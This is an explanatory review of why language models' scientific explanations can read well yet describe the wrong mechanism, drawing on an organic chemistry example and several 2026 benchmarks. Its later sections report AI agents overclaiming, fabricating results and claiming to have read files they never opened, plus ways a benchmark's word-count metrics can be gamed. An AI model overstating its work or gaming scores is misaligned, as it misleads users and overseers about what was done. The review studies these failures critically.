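# The "fluent but not faithful" gap in language models' scientific reasoning

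## What it means for a scientific explanation to be fluent and to be faithful

Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Scientists and students use them to interpret data, summarise papers and propose hypotheses, and much of what they ask for is explanation, such as why a drug fails or why a material cracks. An explanation is fluent if it reads well and faithful if it is true to how the thing works, and people easily mistake fluency for faithfulness. There is a "fluent but not faithful" gap when a model's explanation has the vocabulary and structure of good science, and perhaps the right final answer, but describes the wrong cause.

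### One reaction, two accounts of it

A reaction from introductory organic chemistry shows the gap. 1-Bromobutane is a chain of four carbon atoms with a bromine atom on the end one. When it is warmed with hydroxide, the main product is 1-butanol, because hydroxide replaces the bromine. There are two standard routes for this kind of replacement. In SN1, the carbon–bromine bond breaks first and leaves a positively charged carbon, called a carbocation, which then bonds to hydroxide. In SN2, hydroxide attacks the carbon from the side opposite the bromine while the bromine leaves, in a single step. 1-Bromobutane reacts by SN2 because a carbocation at the end of a chain is very unstable and hydroxide can easily reach the end carbon.

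Now suppose a student asks a model how the reaction works. The reply is a tidy paragraph in which the polar carbon–bromine bond ionises, the solvent stabilises the resulting carbocation, and hydroxide, a strong nucleophile (a species that donates electrons to carbon), captures it to give 1-butanol. The terms are real and the product is right. The mechanism is wrong, and the mistake has a consequence that anyone with a flask can measure. For the SN2 reaction,

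rate = k[RBr][OH⁻]

where RBr is the bromobutane, square brackets stand for concentrations and k is a constant at a given temperature. Doubling the hydroxide doubles the rate. In an SN1 reaction the slow step involves the bromobutane alone, so the rate is k[RBr] and extra hydroxide should make no difference.

Five properties of that reply need separate names. *Fluency* is how well an explanation reads, including its clarity, organisation and use of the field's idiom. *Plausibility* is how believable it seems, true or not, so it depends partly on the reader. The carbocation story will convince plenty of first-year students but very few organic chemists. *Factual accuracy* is the truth of the individual statements. *Outcome correctness* is whether the final answer, prediction or result is right, regardless of the explanation. A *mechanism* is the parts, causes and steps that produce a phenomenon.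 *Mechanistic fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches the real mechanism, including the conditions under which it operates.

A reply can have any of these properties without the others. A chemist's note, "OH in from the back, Br out, same step", has high mechanistic fidelity but hardly any fluency. The bare reply "1-butanol" has outcome correctness but no explanation. Another reply might correctly state that bromide leaves easily, that hydroxide is a strong nucleophile and that the end carbon is uncrowded, but not connect these facts into a sequence of causes, so there is no mechanism to be faithful or unfaithful. A reply might also describe the concerted step perfectly but give bromine's atomic number as 34 instead of 35, a factual error that doesn't affect the mechanism.

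Factual accuracy and mechanistic fidelity are probably the easiest pair to confuse, since both concern truth. Hu, Mei and colleagues (2026) scored them separately in *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, where clinicians graded explanations of immune responses. Their rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each, has one score for whether the named cells, molecules and directions of effect are correct, and others for how much of the requested process an answer includes and whether it links the parts properly. They also define a "critical mechanistic error" as a claim that materially reverses or distorts the central causal account, which excludes leaving out a secondary molecule. By that definition, the carbocation error is critical and the wrong atomic number is minor.

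Internal consistency does not make the carbocation explanation correct either. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, distinguishes coherence, which a reader can assess without checking the facts, from grounding, which requires comparing the explanation with them. The carbocation explanation is entirely coherent, since each step follows from the one before, but its first step does not happen.

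In the essay *The sophist in the server*, the biologists Colangelo and Galli (2026) recall asking a language model for a mechanistic interpretation of a puzzle from their own research, and then for the opposite argument. The model presented both with the same confidence and polish. This is an anecdote about one unnamed model, but the point does not depend on a large sample. At most one of two opposed mechanisms is right, so if both explanations read equally well, the quality of the writing does not indicate which, if either, is correct.

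### Faithful to what?

A chemist who calls an explanation "faithful" would mean that it describes the reaction accurately. In most research on language models' explanations, however, the word means that the explanation reports the considerations that led to the model's answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the standard pair of definitions. An explanation is plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from November 2026, still uses "faithful" in that sense. An unambiguous name for this property is *self-report faithfulness*.

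The terms "plausible" and "faithful to the model" do not cover whether an explanation is scientifically correct. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, why the sky is blue, and they present its answer as an example of a plausible explanation. The model correctly attributed the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which gases in the atmosphere scatter short-wavelength blue light more than other colours.

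An explanation can be faithful in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model's internal computation did run through a carbocation on the way to "1-butanol", and the model reported this. Its self-report would be faithful, but its chemistry would be wrong. Another model might simply recall that bromoalkanes and hydroxide give alcohols, then write out a textbook SN2 account to go with the answer. That account would describe the reaction correctly but misreport how the model reached its answer. Checking whether a self-report is faithful therefore requires a different kind of experiment, such as altering the model's chain of thought (the step-by-step text it writes before its answer) and seeing whether the answer changes.

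Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a good score on one sense cannot stand in for the other, however high it is. They study software that explains a trained scientific model after the fact, for example by crediting each input with a share of the prediction, but their argument also applies to the prose of chatbots. They describe a phenomenon *f*, a model *h\** that approximates it, and an explanation *g\** that approximates the model. Researchers check the model by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and they check the explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither check uses the structure of the phenomenon, so even perfect scores on both don't show whether the model arrives at its outcomes in the way the phenomenon does.

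Oh and Jin accept that a model's reliability is a reason to believe its predictions, whatever goes on inside it, but not its claims about mechanism. This seems right. If a model always predicts the correct alcohol, we should trust its predictions about alcohols. But if a flawless readout showed that the model's workings included a carbocation, nobody should revise the textbook because of it. They would need evidence from outside the chain of thought, such as a rate measurement.

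The literature often blurs the two senses of "faithful". The thesis *Faithful Explanation Regeneration via Cauchy–Schwarz Mixture Information Bottleneck* requires a faithful explanation to support "the model decision or task output", which covers both why the model chose an answer and why the answer is correct. In *PertReason*, a benchmark on how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean agreement with a reference biological pathway.

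### The inheritance from translation

Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, trace the contrast between fluency and faithfulness to Friedrich Schleiermacher, who wrote in 1813 that a translator either moves the reader toward the writer or the writer toward the reader. Evaluators of machine translation have scored the two qualities separately. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is in the new language, and adequacy (or faithfulness) is how well it preserves the original's content.

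Separate scores made it possible to name a particular kind of failure. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, called a translation *h* "fluently inadequate", measured against a human reference translation *r*, when

fluency(h) > τ_f and adequacy(h, r) < τ_a

with τ_f and τ_a as cut-offs. They set the fluency cut-off so that 90% of human reference translations would pass, and the adequacy cut-off so that 99% of deliberately mismatched sentence pairs would fail. Across 36 systems covering six languages, the neural systems, then fairly new, made this error more often than the older statistical ones. Improving a system by adapting it to its subject matter reduced the error. The worry was the one that now attaches to scientific explanations: readers may trust the content because the sentence is good.

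Work on turning tables of data into sentences added another sense of "faithful". *Sticking to the Facts* (2019) has raters assess fluency and faithfulness in separate questions. Under its instructions, a sentence is faithful only if the table or the writer's background knowledge supports everything in it, and additional information makes it unfaithful "even if the information is true or interesting". Faithfulness in this sense therefore depends on that support rather than on whether the sentence is true.

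The phrase "fluent but not faithful" has no single agreed source, though Martindale and colleagues' "fluent but not adequate" is similar. The analogy with translation is imperfect because a translation assessor has the original text, whereas an evaluator must compare a scientific explanation with what happens in the flask or the cell. That comparison requires a *reference mechanism*, one that investigators have already established by other means. There is one for bromobutane, but not for many questions at the edge of research, where people would most like help from a model.

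### Four requirements for a faithful mechanism

One usable standard for mechanistic faithfulness comes from research on virtual cells, which are computational models that predict how a living cell will respond when something disturbs it. In *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a roadmap for these models, Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026) observe that papers in their field tend to move from claims about prediction to claims about mechanism without better evidence, and that a pathway label added after a prediction can sound convincing with no causal support. They propose four criteria, all stricter than plausibility, and these also apply to bromobutane with little adjustment.

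**Consistency under intervention.** When an experimenter changes a proposed cause, the effect should change in the predicted direction. In the reaction of bromobutane with hydroxide, doubling the hydroxide concentration doubles the rate, which the SN2 account predicts and the SN1 account does not. Doubling the bromobutane concentration doubles the rate on either account, so it can't distinguish them. A single run with hydroxide in large excess can't either, because the hydroxide concentration barely changes and the bromobutane disappears along the same curve that SN1 would give. The experimenter has to repeat the run at a different hydroxide concentration. Such a change in conditions, under which a correct mechanism still predicts the result and a wrong one fails, is called a *regime shift*.

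An explanation should be **specific to its context**, changing when the relevant circumstances do. If the bromine is on a carbon with three carbon neighbours, as in 2-bromo-2-methylpropane, substitution in a watery solvent does go through a carbocation. A model that gives the carbocation mechanism for both compounds is accidentally right about one and wrong about the other.

An explanation should not change when irrelevant details of the question change. The mechanism should stay the same if the question calls 1-bromobutane "n-butyl bromide" or replaces sodium hydroxide with potassium hydroxide. This criterion is weak on its own, since a model that always answers "carbocation" would meet it.

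**Openness to challenge by independent assays.** Other kinds of measurement should be able to count against the explanation. The carbocation explanation is open to such challenges, but it does not survive them. Chemists can replace one hydrogen on the end carbon with deuterium, its heavier isotope, which gives that carbon a left- or right-handed arrangement. Attack from the back reverses the arrangement, whereas a flat carbocation, open on both faces, would give a mixture of the two. Chemists can also look for 2-butanol, because a carbocation at the end of the chain would tend to rearrange into a more stable one on the next carbon along.

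Li and colleagues value an explanation that withstands these challenges even if it is partial, so an SN2 account that omits the solvent's role can still be valuable. Cells are a harder case than bromobutane because independent assays in cells vary widely in cost and speed.

### Outcome against mechanism

Crossing outcome correctness with mechanistic fidelity gives four possibilities, and the bromobutane question can fill them all.

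| | Right mechanism | Wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | One concerted step; 1-butanol | Carbocation first; 1-butanol |
| **Wrong outcome** | One concerted step, then a slip in naming the product as 2-butanol | Carbocation first, which rearranges; 2-butanol |

A grader who checks only the final answer can tell the rows apart but not the columns, so a right outcome with a wrong mechanism earns the same full mark as a sound explanation. In the wrong-mechanism column, the model that reasons more consistently from the carbocation is the one that loses the mark. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, draws the same matrix for AI agents in a simulated particle detector. These agents are language models that work through a task by running code and using other tools.

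Benchmarks have recorded both correct answers reached through flawed reasoning and wrong answers reached through largely sound reasoning. *oMeBench* (2025), a benchmark of organic reaction mechanisms, includes an example in which implausible steps lead to the correct product. Of the errors it records for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.3% are due to intermediates with impossible valences or charges. *ScienceArena* (2026), which tested models on recent science olympiads, includes the opposite case. On one problem from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a human expert judged GPT-5's theoretical analysis correct, but the model had read the wrong point off the right curve. It scored 0.3 out of 0.5, whereas it would have scored zero if only the final answer had been graded.

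The number of solutions in the hidden cell depends heavily on what counts as a wrong mechanism. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 had a right answer and no error, and 24 had a right answer but an error somewhere in the reasoning, which is about one in six of the 154 right answers. But the paper counts any false claim as an error, even a wrong number, and only two of the 24 had a substantive failure in the argument. The hidden cell may therefore be quite small for strong models on questions of this kind.

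Kim and colleagues obtained a very different picture from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in July 2026. The model had to predict whether a gene's activity would rise, fall or stay the same after a drug or genetic change, and to list the causal links. A reason counted as right if the links formed a connected path from the change to the gene and recovered at least half of a reference path. With no pathway information in the prompt, 26.9% of responses combined a right answer with a wrong reason. With candidate pathways in the prompt, the 29,477 responses divided like this:

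| | Right reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 9,776 | 837 |
| **Wrong answer** | 16,470 | 2,394 |

The hidden cell nearly emptied, but this does not show that the model understood much. Its balanced accuracy, the average over the three possible answers, was 0.364 with the pathways and 0.343 without them, while guessing would give 0.333. Most likely, the model copied the links from the prompt and still largely guessed the result. The reference paths are also only a proxy for the biology. An expert who audited 160 of them judged 58.1% supported by the literature, 38.8% uncertain and the rest unsupported.

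## Scoring the writing and the mechanism separately

The simplest way to look for the gap is to score an explanation separately for how well it reads and how closely it matches the mechanism, then compare the two scores. A grader might give the carbocation account of bromobutane 9 out of 10 for fluency and 2 for mechanistic fidelity, and give the chemist's terse note about attack from the back 3 for fluency and 9 for fidelity. After a few hundred such pairs of scores, the grader could see whether a model's explanations tend to score higher for fluency than for fidelity.

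The subtraction is trickier than it looks, because two scales that both run from 0 to 10 need not mean the same thing. Suppose graders are lenient and add *a* points to what the writing deserves and *b* points to what the mechanism deserves. Then

observed gap = true gap + (a − b)

and a gap of one point may only mean that graders are a point kinder about prose. Comparing models is safer. If the same graders treat two models alike, the term a − b appears in both gaps and cancels when we subtract one gap from the other. It cancels less well when a model's scores are close to the top of a scale, where leniency has no room to show. And no arithmetic helps if a score doesn't measure the quality in its name, which has been the bigger problem in practice.

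### Correct facts, missing links

Hu and colleagues' study of immune explanations comes closest to scoring mechanistic fidelity directly. They wrote 24 questions about myeloid cells, a family of white blood cells that includes neutrophils and macrophages, in the linings of the gut, airways, and urinary and genital tracts. On 1 August 2026 they put each question to five models with web search, in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which produced 480 answers. Two clinicians from a panel of 20 experts independently scored each answer without knowing which model had written it.

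This area of biology suits the purpose because the same cell can protect tissue at one stage and damage it at another. Neutrophils, for instance, release webs of DNA that trap microbes, but webs that persist can injure the surrounding tissue. A model can name all the cells and molecules correctly and still get the order or direction of their effects wrong.

The Mechanistic Fidelity Score adds up scores for six domains, each rated from 0 to 4. The domains are factual accuracy, completeness, the links between cells (which the rubric calls "crosstalk integration"), fit to the particular tissue or disease, treatment of a cell's helpful and harmful roles, and whether the answer's confidence matches the evidence.

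| Domain | Kimi K3 | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | ChatGPT 5.6 Luna | Xiaomi V2.5 Pro Ultra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 3.82 | 3.86 | 3.02 | 2.91 | 3.11 |
| Completeness | 3.58 | 3.75 | 2.33 | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| Crosstalk integration | 3.00 | 3.06 | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.85 |
| Tissue and disease specificity | 3.58 | 3.64 | 2.94 | 2.90 | 2.71 |
| Helpful and harmful roles | 3.54 | 3.20 | 2.58 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
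| Fit to the evidence | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.11 | 2.22 | 1.93 |
| **Total out of 24** | 20.65 | 20.43 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.27 |

All five models score higher on facts than on the links between cells. The gap is about 0.8 points for Kimi K3 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and between 1.0 and 1.26 for the three weaker models, which score about 3 on facts (largely correct) and just under 2 on links (a 2 means partly correct with important gaps). Stricter grading of links could explain the part of the gap that all five share, but not by itself the wider gap in the weaker models. However, the two leaders' fact scores are so close to the maximum of 4 that the scale may understate their gap.

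However, the weaker models fall furthest behind on completeness rather than links, which means their answers mainly leave things out. On average, the two leading models score 0.8 points higher than the other three for facts, 1.1 higher for links and almost 1.5 higher for completeness.

The results for critical errors fit that reading. The experts also marked whether each answer contained a critical error, such as describing persistent DNA webs as purely protective. Of 960 ratings, 906 were "no", 54 (5.6%) were "uncertain" and none was "yes". Hu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the answers were sound, since their definition makes critical errors rare by design. The experts also had no separately agreed reference mechanism for each question. Still, no expert definitely identified an answer like the carbocation account, which was complete and confident but wrong at its core. The weaker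 models mostly gave incomplete mechanisms, which is a milder fault than giving false ones.

How far can we trust the numbers? The measure of agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It was 0.709 overall, which is respectable, but it varied a great deal by language:

| Panel | Experts | Alpha | Average difference between two ratings (of 24) |
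|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0.856 | 2.26 |
| Traditional Chinese | 6 | 0.735 | 1.88 |
| Japanese | 2 | 0.487 | 0.62 |
| Simplified Chinese | 8 | 0.305 | 5.15 |

The two experts for Japanese gave almost everything close to full marks, and alpha tends to be low when scores hardly vary, so the low Japanese figure doesn't reflect much disagreement. The Simplified Chinese experts did disagree, by more than five points on average.

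Each panel graded only one language, so score differences between languages could come from the models or from the graders. Xiaomi's model averaged 14.60 overall, but 9.94 in English and 22.27 in Japanese. It may have explained immunology much better in Japanese, or the Japanese panel may have graded more leniently. The top of the ranking is more reliable, since Kimi K3 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol took the first two places in all four panels. Questions that Hu and colleagues designed to require more integration did not measurably change the differences between models.

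The experts in Hu and colleagues' study never scored readability, so the study can't show that the weaker models' answers read well. This matters because Hu and colleagues were motivated by the concern that a fluent answer can still omit a key feedback loop, and they later suggest that their domains capture something fluency does not. The same experts could have provided the missing comparison by also scoring readability from 0 to 4.

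### When a formula does the scoring

A June 2026 benchmark of battery research attempts to score both the writing and the mechanism. It contains 2,645 problems extracted automatically from scientific papers. Each describes a failure, such as a cathode that loses capacity when it charges and discharges quickly. The system under test must propose a fix, set out its reasoning in steps and explain why the fix should work. The source paper's hypothesis serves as a reference.

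The developers tested ChemDFM-8B, a small model specialised in chemistry, along with three set-ups of Google's Gemini and two agent systems, AI-Researcher and Open Co-Scientist. They scored every proposal on six metrics from 0 to 1. Three of these matter most here, and the labels below are plain versions of the originals:

| | Coherence of reasoning | Alignment with the problem | Mechanistic specificity |
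|---|---|---|---|
| Published hypotheses | 0.763 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| ChemDFM-8B | 0.554 | 0.257 | 0.171 |
| Gemini with retrieval | 0.745 | 0.188 | 0.040 |
| AI-Researcher | 0.740 | 0.188 | 0.039 |
| Open Co-Scientist | 0.739 | 0.158 | 0.042 |
| Gemini, weak set-up | 0.720 | 0.179 | 0.038 |

Without retrieval, Gemini scored 0.746 for coherence and 0.038 for specificity, almost the same as with it. At first sight, these scores show the "fluent but not faithful" gap. The general-purpose systems reason smoothly but hardly specify a mechanism, while ChemDFM-8B has the opposite profile.

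The developers calculate all six metrics with fixed formulas instead of a model judge, for good reasons. A formula gives the same score every time. Scoring the whole benchmark takes under 90 seconds and costs almost nothing, while a model judge would cost an estimated $150 to $400. Anyone can also inspect the formulas, and doing so changes how the table should be interpreted.

Coherence rests on word overlap. For any two passages, let *J* be the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. Each pair of neighbouring steps in the reasoning then earns

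p = 1 − |J − 0.25| / 0.75

which is highest when the steps share a quarter of their vocabulary. The developers chose that target because neighbouring steps in the reference set share about that much. The rest of the metric gives credit for overlap between the last step and the hypothesis, for little repetition among the steps, and for steps of roughly 70 to 80 words.

None of this depends on whether one step follows from another. Swapping "increases" and "decreases" throughout a proposal would reverse its causal claims but leave every overlap and word count unchanged, so the coherence score would stay the same. The metric is a fairly crude measure of one aspect of fluency, whether the proposal has the shape of a well-organised argument.

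Specificity also comes largely from vocabulary. The developers drew up a list of 44 specialist terms for electrochemical mechanisms, such as "Butler–Volmer" (an equation for the current at an electrode), a list of 23 terms for materials and components, and a list of 13 vague words such as "promising". If a proposal contains *h*, *m* and *v* terms from these lists, the vocabulary part of its score is

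3 × (3h + 1.5m + 0.5v) / 173

up to a maximum of 1. Even the vague words add a little. The other parts count physical quantities with units, count laboratory techniques such as X-ray diffraction, and compare the length of the mechanism text with the length of the hypothesis. A wrong mechanism earns as much as a right one if it uses the same terms. By this kind of measure, a carbocation account full of nucleophiles and activation energies would easily beat the chemist's correct note.

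The general-purpose systems' scores of 0.74 for coherence and 0.04 for specificity are more fairly compared with those of the published hypotheses than read as percentages. The systems nearly match the published hypotheses for coherence but have about a fifth of their specificity. The specificity scale is so demanding that even the published hypotheses reach only 0.207. A proposal that relied on specialist terms alone would need 20 of the 44 to get full marks for vocabulary, and hardly any sensible proposal would contain that many.

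That difference probably reflects something real. In the developers' worked example, a cathode conducts lithium ions and electrons poorly. A vague proposal to optimise its composition and microstructure scores 0.74 for coherence and 0.03 for specificity. Another proposal, to add molybdenum and niobium, explains how these metals would stabilise the channels that lithium moves through, and scores 0.69 and 0.51. The first proposal clearly has almost no content. But the metric does not test whether a proposal is correct, so the second would get the same scores even if the metals did not stabilise the channels.

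The alignment metric is harder to defend. Part of it counts causal phrases such as "thereby" and "leading to", and gives full marks for four different ones. Another part uses word overlap between the problem and the hypothesis when the data contain no separate description of the failure. Published hypotheses score lowest on alignment, at 0.110. The developers suggest that real hypotheses can be narrower and share less of the problem's wording, while a model's answer may repeat it. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that the metric favours repeating the problem.

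This matters because alignment helps define one of the benchmark's failure categories, "fluent but misaligned", which covers proposals with coherence above 0.65 and alignment below 0.15. The category holds 22.6% of proposals from Gemini without retrieval and 22.8% from Open Co-Scientist, but only 1.0% from ChemDFM-8B. Its definition has the same form as Martindale and colleagues' definition of a fluently inadequate translation, but the cut-offs are hard to reconcile with the results for human work. The published hypotheses average 0.763 for coherence and 0.110 for alignment, which meets both conditions, yet the developers' error table puts none of them in the category.

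The other three metrics have similar weaknesses. The novelty score mainly measures how little a hypothesis resembles its nearest neighbours in the collection, with a bonus for terms from other fields, including "silk" and "quantum". Plausibility depends partly on words such as "low-cost" and partly on a label for the strength of the source paper's evidence. The score for breaking down the problem depends partly on length, and that part is highest when the core problem is 15% to 50% as long as the full statement.

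### Gaming tests, judges and a ranking that does not add up

The developers did try to fool their own benchmark. They generated 75 fake proposals in each of three styles and compared their scores with those of the original outputs:

| Style of fake | Change in alignment | Change in specificity | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuffed with jargon | +0.068 | −0.131 | −0.035 |
| Repeating the problem | +0.133 | −0.130 | −0.035 |
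| Long, empty reasoning | +0.060 | −0.149 | −0.054 |

All three styles gained on alignment but scored lower overall, and the developers conclude that the combined score is harder to game than any single metric. The jargon attack lowered specificity, which is odd because that metric counts jargon. The fakes probably replaced detailed proposals instead of padding vague ones. Specificity fell by 0.13 and cannot go below zero, so the originals must have averaged at least 0.13, more than three times what the general-purpose systems scored.

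If so, the test leaves out the more important case, in which a system adds technical terms to a vague proposal. Under the published formula, each new term from the lists raises the vocabulary score until it reaches the maximum. Anyone who had read the formulas could get full marks for specificity with 20 specialist terms, five quantities, four laboratory techniques and a long enough mechanism paragraph, even if the chemistry were wrong.

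As an outside check, the developers had two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose between pairs of proposals on 50 problems, showing each pair in both orders. The judges disagreed too much to confirm or refute the benchmark. Their agreement with each other was only 0.32. Flash agreed with the benchmark's overall score at a rate of 0.60 and Pro at 0.40, and switching the order of the proposals changed the verdict at a rate of 0.236. In the comparison between ChemDFM-8B and Gemini without retrieval, Pro judged 36 of the 50 pairs to be ties, while Flash judged five to be ties and strongly preferred ChemDFM-8B.

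The overall score has a more basic problem. It is a weighted sum of the six metrics, with 0.20 for coherence, 0.20 for alignment, 0.18 for specificity, 0.15 each for novelty and plausibility, and 0.12 for breaking down the problem. For ChemDFM-8B this gives

0.20(0.554) + 0.20(0.257) + 0.18(0.171) + 0.15(0.724) + 0.15(0.385) + 0.12(0.562) = 0.427

which is the reported figure. The published hypotheses also come out as reported, at 0.467. The general-purpose systems do not:

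| | Reported overall score | Score from the stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-8B | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| Gemini with retrieval | 0.388 | 0.438 |
| AI-Researcher | 0.386 | 0.432 |
| Open Co-Scientist | 0.379 | 0.430 |
| Gemini, weak set-up | 0.379 | 0.419 |

With the stated weights, at least three general-purpose systems rank above ChemDFM-8B, which the developers report as the best system by a clear margin. They do not mention this discrepancy when they discuss the weights.

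The discrepancy seems to come from the novelty scores. In the developers' equal-weight ranking, Gemini with retrieval gets 0.330. The plain average of its six metrics is 0.450, but it becomes 0.330 if novelty counts as zero. The equal-weight scores of the other three general-purpose systems in the table also match the average with novelty counted as zero, to three decimal places, whereas ChemDFM-8B's score includes its novelty in full. The totals in the main ranking are consistent with novelty scores of about 0.38 or 0.39 for the four general-purpose systems, but the results table gives them between 0.65 and 0.72. Perhaps the developers recalculated novelty and did not update every total.

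If this is an error, the separate metrics still hold, but the claim that ChemDFM-8B is best overall does not. ChemDFM-8B does have some other support. In a sample of 500 problems, its proposals were closest to the published hypotheses on all four standard measures of text similarity, though a model specialised in chemistry could be expected to write like a chemistry paper.

### Presentation and accuracy on real requests

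Unlike these two evaluations, *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts a score for writing next to a judgement of whether the science is right. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues work at K-Dense, a company that runs an AI research agent. They drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on its platform and kept the 178 that ran to completion under all nine models tested. Each task is a user's first message, word for word, with any attached files. For example, a scientist might send gene-activity data and ask which genes differ and whether a difference between batches of samples is real.

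Each model worked on each task as an agent with the same tools between 6 and 12 August 2026, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three model judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5, then scored every run from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, with the models' names removed. The judges could open the files each run left, and looked at four on average.

Two of the dimensions relate directly to the gap. "Communication" covers structure, clarity, length and register, so it is close to fluency. "Scientific accuracy" covers claims, methods, statistics, units, formulas and citations. The last column of the table comes from a separate list of failures that judges could mark.

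| Model | Scientific accuracy | Communication | Assessments marked for overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.12 | 8.80 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.64 | 8.51 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.31 | 8.38 | 32.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.98 | 8.35 | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.85 | 8.31 | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.49 | 7.76 | 68.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.22 | 5.43 | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.69 | 6.54 | 44.2% |
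| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.62 | 3.85 | 27.3% |

The average score is 7.33 for communication and 6.22 for accuracy. Every model scores higher on communication than on accuracy, by 0.21 to 2.26 points. More lenient grading of prose could produce a gap for every model, but it does not easily explain why Gemini 3.6 Flash's gap is more than three times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A small gap can mean that a model is good at both presentation and science or bad at both, so it is only meaningful alongside the two scores. The smallest gaps belong to Muse Spark 1.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which are among the three weakest models overall. More than half of their runs broke off before finishing, which hurt the presentation as well as the science.

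The judges also disagreed much more about accuracy than about communication. Two judges' scores for the same run differed on average by 1.47 points for accuracy, the largest disagreement on any dimension, and by 0.59 for communication. The accuracy disagreement is larger than the average gap of 1.11. Part of it is probably due to strictness, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a point lower overall than the other two judges, and averaging over 1,602 runs doesn't remove that difference. We can therefore be more confident in the direction of the gap than in its size.

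GPT-5.6 Luna's results show how much a model's standing can depend on the evaluation. The clinicians recruited by Hu and colleagues put it almost six points out of 24 behind Kimi K3, but it is ahead of Kimi K3 on accuracy in Brueckner and colleagues' evaluation, which used different tasks, gave the models more tools and asked for maximum thinking. One of the three judges in that evaluation, from the same model family as Luna, ranked it second of the nine models overall, while the other two ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues call Luna's combined ranking their least trustworthy number. However, family bias can't fully explain the difference between the two evaluations, because even the two unrelated judges put Luna within 0.1 points of Kimi K3.

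Accuracy in this sense also covers more than mechanistic fidelity. Many of the requests are for an analysis, not an explanation, and a model loses points for choosing the wrong statistical test just as it does for giving the wrong mechanism. The scores suggest that the models are better at writing than at science in general, but the scores don't measure how often a well-written answer named the wrong cause.

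### Overclaiming

The most common failure in Brueckner and colleagues' list of 16 is overclaiming, where the final answer overstates the quality, completeness or certainty of what the agent did. Judges marked it in 31.4% of 4,806 assessments. At least one of the three judges marked it in 54.4% of runs, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%.

Overclaiming is a different fault from a wrong mechanism. An agent working out from rate data how bromobutane reacts with hydroxide might correctly report a single concerted step, but falsely add that it had compared runs at several hydroxide concentrations when it had looked at only one. This isn't quite a failure of self-report faithfulness either, which concerns the reasons behind an answer. But overclaiming can hide a wrong mechanism effectively, because a reader who believes that someone has done the decisive check has little reason to repeat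 it.

Overclaiming often accompanies worse faults, appearing in 94% of the assessments that judges marked for fabricated results and 92% of those they marked for misuse of statistics. Brueckner and colleagues suspect that several of these errors come from one habit, writing a complete story whether or not the work is finished. But some of the overlap is true by definition, since an agent that presents invented numbers as computed ones has overstated what it did. Many other cases must have seemed mild to the judges, because honesty had the second-highest average score of any dimension, 7.30.

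Models with similar overall scores can have very different rates of overclaiming. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 scored 7.46 and 7.61 overall, but judges marked Luna for overclaiming in 9.7% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%. If this difference holds up, developers could reduce overclaiming without waiting for more capable models. The panel is again a reason for doubt, because the two GPT-5.6 models had the lowest rates and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges. Sol scored its own runs 0.83 points too high overall, after adjustment for its general strictness and the other judges' opinions. It is unclear whether this bias also affected its marks for overclaiming.

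A cleaner measurement compares what an agent reports with the log of what it did. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents and then checked which files each had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs where they overclaimed as in runs where they covered every file. The tasks were not scientific, but the log records which files an agent opened, so no judge has to assess the agent's tone.

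Files also matter in Brueckner and colleagues' results, where 47.9% of runs ended without producing one. Some requests needed only a written answer, but in 22.6% of assessments judges reported missing files that the agent had promised or the task clearly required. Gemma 4 31B averaged 6.54 for communication but 2.09 for the quality of its files, so a judge who read only its final message would have had a much better impression of it.

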